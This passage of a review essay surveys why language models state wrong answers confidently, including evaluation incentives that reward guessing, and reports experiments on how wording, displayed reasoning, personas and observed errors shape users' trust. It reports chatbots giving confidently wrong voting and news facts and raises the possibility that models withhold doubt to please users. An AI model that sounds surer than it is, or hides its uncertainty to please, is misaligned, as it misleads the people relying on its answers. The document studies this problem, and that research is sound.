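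All these studies also asked models to state their confidence as a number, which few users do. In ordinary conversation, a model may use the same wording for an answer it is 60% confident in as for one it is 95% confident in.

### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation for confident errors. It treats the two stages of training separately. A model first learns to imitate a very large body of text (pretraining), and the developer then adjusts it to be a helpful assistant (post-training).

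Pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from other facts. Birthdays are the paper's main example. If a birthday never appears in the text, the model can only guess, and any guess will look like a birthday. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers borrow a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be one never seen before. With at least 99% probability, the error rate on such facts satisfies

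$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E| is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If sr is 20% and N is 100 million, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%, so a well-calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

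The bound applies only to models that have only been pretrained. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates the text badly, so δ is large. Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about the birthdays it has not seen, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even if the model is picking someone's birthday at random. For example, two models might each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60. The model that guesses scores 70 on average and makes 30 errors, so a developer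 who chooses between them by test score will probably choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, which does not match its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, the expected score is 0.2, and the same model should answer. In the example of the two models, a threshold of 0.75 leaves the honest one with 60 points and gives the bluffer 70 − 90 = −20.

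The proposal would change when a model answers more than how it sounds. At a threshold of 0.75, a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and the scoring gives it no reason to sound more doubtful at 76%. A test that used the Brier score would reward the model for stating how sure it is. The penalty also works only if the model estimates its chances of being right fairly accurately. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, whose average estimate was 62%, would have abstained on most of the 87 conjectures at a threshold of 0.75, but at 0.5 it would have attempted them all and lost many points.

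Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that adding more tests for hallucination will help while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in today's chatbots comes from how tests are scored.

Other evidence points to post-training more generally. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for its answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and colleagues, according to which training for reward makes a model overconfident, while training on example answers tends to leave it calibrated. However, Kalai and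 colleagues note that post-training also reduces some errors, such as repeating common misconceptions.

If the people or programs that assign rewards prefer confident answers, that would explain the pattern well. Kalai and colleagues' survey of ten benchmarks offers only slight evidence of such a preference, all of it from WildBench, the only one that does not grade answers simply as right or wrong. In WildBench, a language model scores each reply from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts. This evidence comes from one set of instructions for a model, and human raters may behave differently.

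The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* gives two possible reasons why a model might not express doubt. It may have no internal signal that the answer is doubtful, or it may have one and omit it because training has made it tend to please users. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that such a signal exists. The researchers read a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steered its stated confidence to match, which substantially lowered the calibration error in every model they tested. So models hold useful information about their own accuracy that they fail to state. The experiment cannot show whether they omit it because of a tendency to please users.

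### Error rates in everyday use

A model's success in research mathematics is a poor guide to its accuracy on everyday tasks. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models process text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. ChatGPT's voice mode may have failed on "seventeen" for a similar reason, although spelling the word out did not help.

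Errors about voting rules are more consequential. Just before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The evidence comes from a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day.

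The rate of wrong or outdated information depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave such information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four products, Perplexity and three from Google, averaged about 7%, assuming every product answered the same number of questions. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

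Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through Claude's developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar. If so, inactive safeguards explain little of the error rate. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

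The voting study and ConfidenceBench measure different things, so Claude could do poorly on the first even though a Claude model tied for the best score on the second. The voting study counted errors and did not ask the chatbots how sure they were. Registration deadlines also depend on current local information that a model may not have seen in training. In its *election safeguards update*, Anthropic explains that Claude needs web search to find recent developments. The company used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether Claude would search when it should. The date of a deadline looks like an easy question to a voter, so a voter who assumes that chatbots find the same questions easy as people do has no reason to expect an error.

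News questions produce higher error rates. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also reported a 90% failure rate, which counts bias and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that the chatbots often gave the faulty answers confidently, which made them more misleading.

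Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, writes that more than half of the chatbot answers in the BBC's 2025 news test contained significant errors. Bittel describes the same share as having "significant issues", which include missing context and wrongly attributed sources. About a fifth of the answers introduced factual mistakes, and about one in eight of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or invented. The one-fifth figure is the better measure of how often a chatbot misinforms someone about the news, and the invented quotations are probably the errors readers are least likely to suspect.

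It is not clear that chatbots are improving at this. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But chatbots did "surprisingly well" in an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Google still objected that the test's queries were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first objection applies to most of these tests. Their designers choose questions on which errors are likely or harmful, so the results do not show how often chatbots are wrong across everything people ask.

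Developers tell users that their products make mistakes. Michael and colleagues quote OpenAI's notice to ChatGPT users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and Anthropic encourages people to verify anything important through official sources. The advice is sound, but it applies equally to every answer, so it does not help a voter tell the right deadline from the wrong one.

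## Experiments on how wording shapes belief in an answer

A reader who cannot check a chatbot's answer has to judge it by its text. In a 2025 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. They gave 301 adults in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The experiments show how users form an impression of a model's capability before they have seen it make an error.

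### Judging an answer by its text

The answers came from three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from a standard test that ranges from high-school to professional level. The third model, GPT-4o mini, answered trivia questions in a few words. The paper calls it GPT-4o, which is a larger model.

The researchers also needed each model's internal confidence, which users don't see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

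In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The second experiment changed the wording of the explanations, and the last column of the table gives the result when the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
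| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

With the default wording, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' internal confidence.

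Readers were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues wanted questions from every level of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident by 22 points. But the selection can't be the whole explanation, because it hardly changed PaLM 2's accuracy (51% before and 50% after), and PaLM 2's readers had the largest calibration error.

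Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging answers about it. For GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Length and hedging

For the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer. Each version came in three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and the stated level of certainty, in about nine words. Another 179 people rated these answers.

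Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, and "I am somewhat sure" lowered it less. The Bayes factor for each step was above 100 with all three models, which means the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording made a difference than if it made none.

Longer explanations raised readers' confidence in the answers. The evidence was strong that long explanations raised it more than short ones (a Bayes factor of 25), and stronger still that short ones raised it more than none at all (above 100). The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. Readers apparently took length as a sign of quality. If the people who rate answers during training do the same, models will learn to write long explanations whether or not their answers are right.

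Both AUC figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. "I am not sure" was as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one, so relying on it didn't help readers tell them apart.

The instruction to sound unsure changed the content of explanations as well as their tone. In one question, about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, the right answer is velocity. When GPT-3.5 was told to explain briefly why it was unsure of this answer, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and then chose another option. A reader who doubted that reply may have been reacting to the contradiction rather than the uncertain wording. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their original explanations in a more or less certain tone, and the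 results were similar, so such contradictions probably don't explain the effect.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond to hedges, a model could help them by hedging only when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a simple rule. For a model confidence p and two thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, the explanation begins

$$\begin{cases}\text{“I am not sure”} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1\\ \text{“I am somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2\\ \text{“I am sure”} & \text{if } p > \theta_2\end{cases}$$

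For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. An answer with a confidence of 0.46 would start with "I am not sure", and one with 0.9 would start with "I am sure".

The researchers simulated a chatbot that followed this rule, using ratings they already had. No participant used such a chatbot. Different people had seen the same answer with different wording, so for each question the researchers kept only the ratings from people who happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen.

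As the table shows, matched wording improved both calibration and discrimination for every model. With GPT-3.5, it closed about two thirds of the gap in AUC between readers and the model. With GPT-4o mini, readers' confidence became better calibrated than the model's own. The model's confidence tended to be too low on trivia, and readers probably discounted some of the uncertainty it expressed.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the best thresholds and to test them. But the exact threshold doesn't matter much. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, which is still better than with the default wording. A live test would be more convincing, since people who noticed that a chatbot's hedges were informative might learn to rely on them more.

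In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer after reading the model's. They were right no more often when the wording matched the model's confidence. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time.

This is less discouraging than it sounds. A model picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so even if that probability is only 40%, a reader who knows nothing about the subject can't expect to do better by choosing one of the other three. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps people who can look it up, ask an expert or put off the decision, but participants in the experiment could do none of these.

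### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning along with an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how confident this reasoning sounds and whether it contains a mistake. Each of the 68 participants asked an AI six factual questions. The reasoning it showed was either sound or flawed, and ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. In one flawed example, the AI placed Miami in California but still correctly concluded that the city is not on the West Coast.

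Average trust in the answer was 4.14 out of 5 when the reasoning ended with a confident sentence, 3.75 when it ended with a doubtful one, and 3.97 when it ended with neither. Trust averaged 4.09 when the reasoning was sound and 3.81 when it was flawed. Changing one sentence from doubtful to confident raised trust by 0.39 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, while a mistake in the reasoning lowered it by 0.28 points. Participants accepted 96% of answers after the confident sentence and 84% after the doubtful one.

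The Miami example suggests a less alarming explanation than tone generally mattering more than mistakes. Someone who knows where Miami is can accept the right answer and ignore the bad reasoning. *Seeing the Reasoning* also can't show whether displaying reasoning raises trust, because every group saw reasoning.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, did include such a group. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and earned money for each correct prediction of whether a candidate would be hired. They decided once alone and again after seeing an AI's recommendation. In the second half of the task, they also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, the most important of the three factors that determined the outcome. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating.

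Participants overruled the AI more often once they knew more than it did, as they should have. But those who saw its reasoning overruled it less than those who didn't. They agreed with 81.3% of its recommendations when the reasoning was brief and 81.7% when it was extensive, compared with 77.3% for participants who saw none. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for participants who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points for those who saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 points for those who saw extensive reasoning. The gains with reasoning may be smaller partly because seeing it had already helped participants a little in the first half, when the AI knew as much as they did.

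Whether the reasoning was brief or extensive made no difference, which seems to conflict with the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found. But their evidence was also strongest for the difference between no explanation and a short one. Perhaps most of the gain in trust comes from giving any reasons at all.

More trust in an answer is not a problem if the answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

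| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Participants who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their judgements were correct 60.4% of the time, the same rate as with arguments for and against, the format the researchers recommend. These results don't support the paper's abstract, which describes displayed reasoning as persuasive but not informative and says that it makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct.

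Readers who saw those arguments accepted wrong answers least often, and hearing the case against an answer plausibly helps. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point difference from the group that saw nothing could easily be chance.

Other experiments offer weaker evidence that displayed reasoning helps. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten logic problems like those in law school admission tests. A summary of the AI's reasoning raised their trust significantly but did not improve their results. With a model that produced long-winded reasoning, people who had to read all of it did worse than those who saw only the answer. Participants in every group substantially overestimated their own scores.

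Readers may also prefer reasoning that is harder to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. Participants liked formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors more easily in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they liked, participants also had high trust and little willingness to verify the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), trust depended mostly on whether people agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Trust hardly changed when the model left out a step.

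Links to sources seem a more promising cue, since readers can follow them. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, citations can also raise trust when the sources barely support the answer.

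### Names, personas and expert labels

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot with a human name and a friendly manner seems more capable than a plain one. Their 2,400 participants in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a name such as Alex, wrote informally, varied its speed and showed warmth. The plainest version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

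Participants rated the humanlike version of the chatbot 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of human-likeness, but did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. In a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, the amounts they gave the two versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.2. The humanlike version did make people write more messages.

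The average may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had a name and an informal style but no added warmth. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these results are tentative. The researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, but their finding of no effect on trust is precise. The finding may not apply to medical or financial advice, and entrusting points to a chatbot is different from believing what it says about a registration deadline.

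It is hard to make a chatbot seem human with just a name and a picture. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight combinations of name, photo and writing style. The differences between them explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human an AI adviser seemed, and writing style mattered most.

Cues to competence have a much larger effect on trust than cues to warmth. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, prompted Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal competence and warmth. Fifty-eight participants, mostly students, talked to the model under every combination of these levels about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Most of the gain from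 competence came between the minimal and medium levels.

But the prompts changed the content of the replies as well as their style. A chatbot told to be minimally competent probably gives worse answers, and people are right to trust it less. The 2.3 points therefore include more than the effect of sounding competent.

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the label but not the answers, as Khadpe and colleagues did with "toddler" and "trained professional". In a larger test, reported in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, 1,502 American adults read health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They trusted the human nurse most, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more than who gave it. Intuitiveness is a poor guide to accuracy, since sound medical advice can be surprising.

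Broader descriptions of the technology also have limited effects. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people who watched a short video presenting language models as companions credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The video had mixed effects on whether people relied on a model's answers.

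### Older models, lay readers and low stakes

The models that Steyvers and colleagues used are far weaker than those of late 2026. A reader who is 90% confident in every answer would be badly overconfident about GPT-3.5, but might be about right about a current model on the same questions. The effects of wording will probably change less as models improve, because they depend on readers rather than on how often the model is right. The experiments on displayed reasoning used newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also found that presentation affected trust.

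Most of the readers had no expertise in the subject. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time if they said they knew the solution, and 47% of the time if they said they could not solve the problem. Wording presumably has less influence on people who can check an answer themselves, but those people also need the chatbot least.

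Steyvers and colleagues paid participants a fixed $5 or $8, so careless estimates didn't reduce their pay. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but Chen and colleagues paid for accuracy and still found that displayed reasoning led people to defer to an AI that knew less than they did. But they paid only 7.5 cents per correct decision, so their study is a weak test of how people behave when an error could mean losing their vote or their health.

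In most of these experiments, people also judged each answer only once, while a chatbot user can ask a follow-up question, look for a source or try the advice. Chen and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants which decisions were correct, so those who trusted the AI too much had little chance to discover their mistake.

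## Experiments in which users see the AI fail

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's mistakes used a statistical model rather than a chatbot. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as admissions officers for a business school and predict how well past applicants had done there. The model made its predictions from the same information. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, another made 15 predictions and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten new applicants.

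Participants earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. On average, they would have earned $1.78 using the model's predictions and $1.38 using their own. But people who had seen the model's predictions, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own predictions.

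Pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. In another of the five studies, 354 people chose between the model and a different participant, and once again, seeing the model's errors made them less likely to choose it.

The effect was smaller in some studies, including two that used a different task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. The larger study had 1,036 participants, most of whom thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its predictions and 55% if they had. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this study to confirm the effect because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

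Part of the lost confidence was justified. Participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen its predictions expected about 15, and the true figure was 6. Seeing the errors therefore made participants' expectations more accurate, though still too high. However, they misjudged how the model compared with their own predictions, which were worse.

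People also noticed their own errors. After seeing their results, they lowered the number of states they expected to rank perfectly from 17 to 8, about the same proportional drop as in their estimates for the model. But when they rated their confidence on a five-point scale, seeing errors lowered only their confidence in the model. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

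Participants in these studies also had less flexibility than a chatbot user. In the admissions task, they had to pick the model or the human for all ten rounds, whereas a chatbot user can accept one answer, reject the next and edit a third. That flexibility probably matters, because *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

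### Algorithm appreciation

Researchers have often cited the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that when the 2015 paper's participants had not seen the model perform, they chose it more often than they chose the human.

In the first of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

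$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{second guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for the same advice from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore revise the guess to 152 if the advice came from the algorithm, but only to 149 if it came from people.

Even a weight of 0.45 was probably too low. Logg and colleagues cite research showing that it is usually best to move halfway towards one other person's estimate, and this advice was the average of 415 guesses. So the algorithm label reduced undertrust in good advice without producing overtrust.

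People also gave more weight to an algorithm's forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two lines of research are compatible if people start with high expectations of an algorithm and lower them when it errs. But errors don't always have this effect. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an argument labelled as coming from a computer system after seeing the system make mistakes.

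### Confidently wrong answers

The statistical model in the admissions task gave predictions without confidence scores. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated question-answering system to test what happens when an AI gives wrong answers with high confidence. Participants saw 60 questions, each with the system's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result and how much they had won or lost.

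The researchers used invented questions because participants had looked up the answers to real ones in an earlier version of the experiment. Participants could therefore judge an answer only by its confidence score and their experience with the system. Ordinarily, 70% of answers were right. Right answers had confidence scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%.

A control group of 39 people saw only the system's normal answers. For 30 others, the system answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then went back to normal. This second group's bets averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and stayed lower to the end. Their judgements were correct 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group.

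Another 40 people saw five right answers with a confidence of only 10% to 40%. Their bets fell less than those of people who saw confidently wrong answers, although still significantly. The two groups' winnings differed less. After the unusual answers, the underconfident group gained 4.2 cents per question and the confidently wrong group 4.0 cents, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. An AI that sounds too unsure may therefore keep more of its users' trust than one that sounds too sure, without being much more useful to them.

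To measure the drop within each person, Dhuliawala and colleagues fitted a model of the form

$$\text{bet}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2\,\mathbb{1}_{t>15} + \dots$$

where t is the number of the question, β₁ is the ordinary trend in a person's bets and β₂ is the change after question 15. They also varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Participants | Change in bet, β₂ (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements after question 40 | Gain per question (cents) |
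|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.8 | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.4 | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4 | 5.3 | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9 | 5.8 | 84% | 2.9 |

Three or more confidently wrong answers had a significant effect on bets, but one did not. Only 27 people saw exactly one, though, and their bets fell slightly, so a single error may still have a small effect.

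The drop levelled off after five errors, perhaps because participants were betting on their own judgement. Someone who had learned that high confidence meant a wrong answer could bet heavily against the system, and more people may have done so after seven or nine errors in a row. This would also explain why their winnings kept falling, since high confidence no longer meant a wrong answer once the system returned to normal. However, most of the students tested by Jones and colleagues did not reverse the advice of a chatbot that was always wrong.

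The group that saw five errors gives the clearest evidence of lasting damage. By the last 20 questions, its members judged answers almost as well as the control group but still bet 1.5 cents less. The whole experiment took under seven minutes on average, so "lasting" here means a few minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction.

The smaller bets may have been rational. By question 15, a typical participant had seen about three right answers and five wrong ones with a confidence above 70%. It took many more questions for right answers to outnumber wrong ones again at that level of confidence.

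Before the errors, the simulated system's confidence was also an unusually good guide to whether it was right. The paper calls its ordinary answers calibrated, but they were underconfident, since every answer above 55% confidence was right. Their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The simulation's settings imply an AUC of about 0.96, far above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for real models. The five errors therefore broke a rule that had worked almost perfectly. Users of a real chatbot have no rule that reliable, so a similar run of errors might surprise them less.

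### Spread to other kinds of question

In another experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, 62 people saw a mix of trivia and maths questions, but the confidently wrong answers appeared on only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over to questions on which the system had made no unusual errors.

One would expect this if users think of an AI as having a single level of ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

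Another possible explanation is that participants stopped trusting the confidence score without concluding anything about the system's knowledge of trivia or maths. Both kinds of question came with the same sort of score, and the questions themselves gave no clue to the right answer. Most chatbots show no score, so with them distrust might spread less from one subject to another, or spread for different reasons.

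### Failures on easy and hard maths problems

Dreyfuss and Raux used real answers from ChatGPT 3.5 to test whether people follow the ability model, in which failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten school maths problems, and earned more for accurate estimates.

On average, the 911 participants expected ChatGPT to get 80% of the problems right, close to its actual 82%. But its success rate was the same on easy and hard problems, while participants expected about 90% on the problems that people found easiest and 65% on the hardest, so they trusted it too much on the former and too little on the latter.

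The next part of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment tested how one result changes such expectations. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and then estimated again. Of the problems ChatGPT failed, the easy ones had been failed by 9% of people and the hard ones by 77%. In the paper's regression, seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than seeing it fail a hard one. The difference was larger for successes, with a solved hard problem raising the estimate by about 13 points more than a solved easy one.

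Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the difference arose because participants were always asked about a hard problem, so another hard problem may have seemed more relevant to it. A failure on an easy problem would be stronger evidence of low general ability but less relevant to the hard problem, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

Participants were no harsher on ChatGPT than on humans for failing at something easy rather than something hard. For human test-takers, the gap between an easy and a hard failure was about 11 points. Far fewer participants judged humans, so the difference from ChatGPT could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that easy mistakes count against machines in particular.

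### A humanlike AI and a "black box"

Seeing more results could teach people where an AI is strong. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 maths problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI. After each choice, participants saw whether the one they had chosen solved the problem. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who should do ten problems of each kind.

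The best plan, giving the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, would get 14.4 of the 20 right on average. Giving everything to the AI would get 13.2 right, and giving everything to humans would get 10.1.

For some participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a humanlike logo and typed out its answers. For others, it was a "black box" that the instructions described without reference to a person. Participants with the humanlike version were more likely to give everything to the AI (34%, versus 15% with the black box) and less likely to choose the best plan (55% versus 73%).

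The humanlike presentation therefore made people more likely to keep using the AI for problems where they could have seen it do worse than humans. The black box also lowered their initial expectations, but the difference in over-adoption remained when the researchers controlled for that. In an earlier round with 309 people, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second round.

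Even with the humanlike version, more than half of the participants in the second round learned to use the AI selectively. That is better than the theory of all-or-nothing adoption predicts for people who judge how hard a problem is for an AI entirely by how hard it is for humans. But participants had it easier than chatbot users do, because the problems came in two labelled groups and participants learned the result of every choice.

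### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

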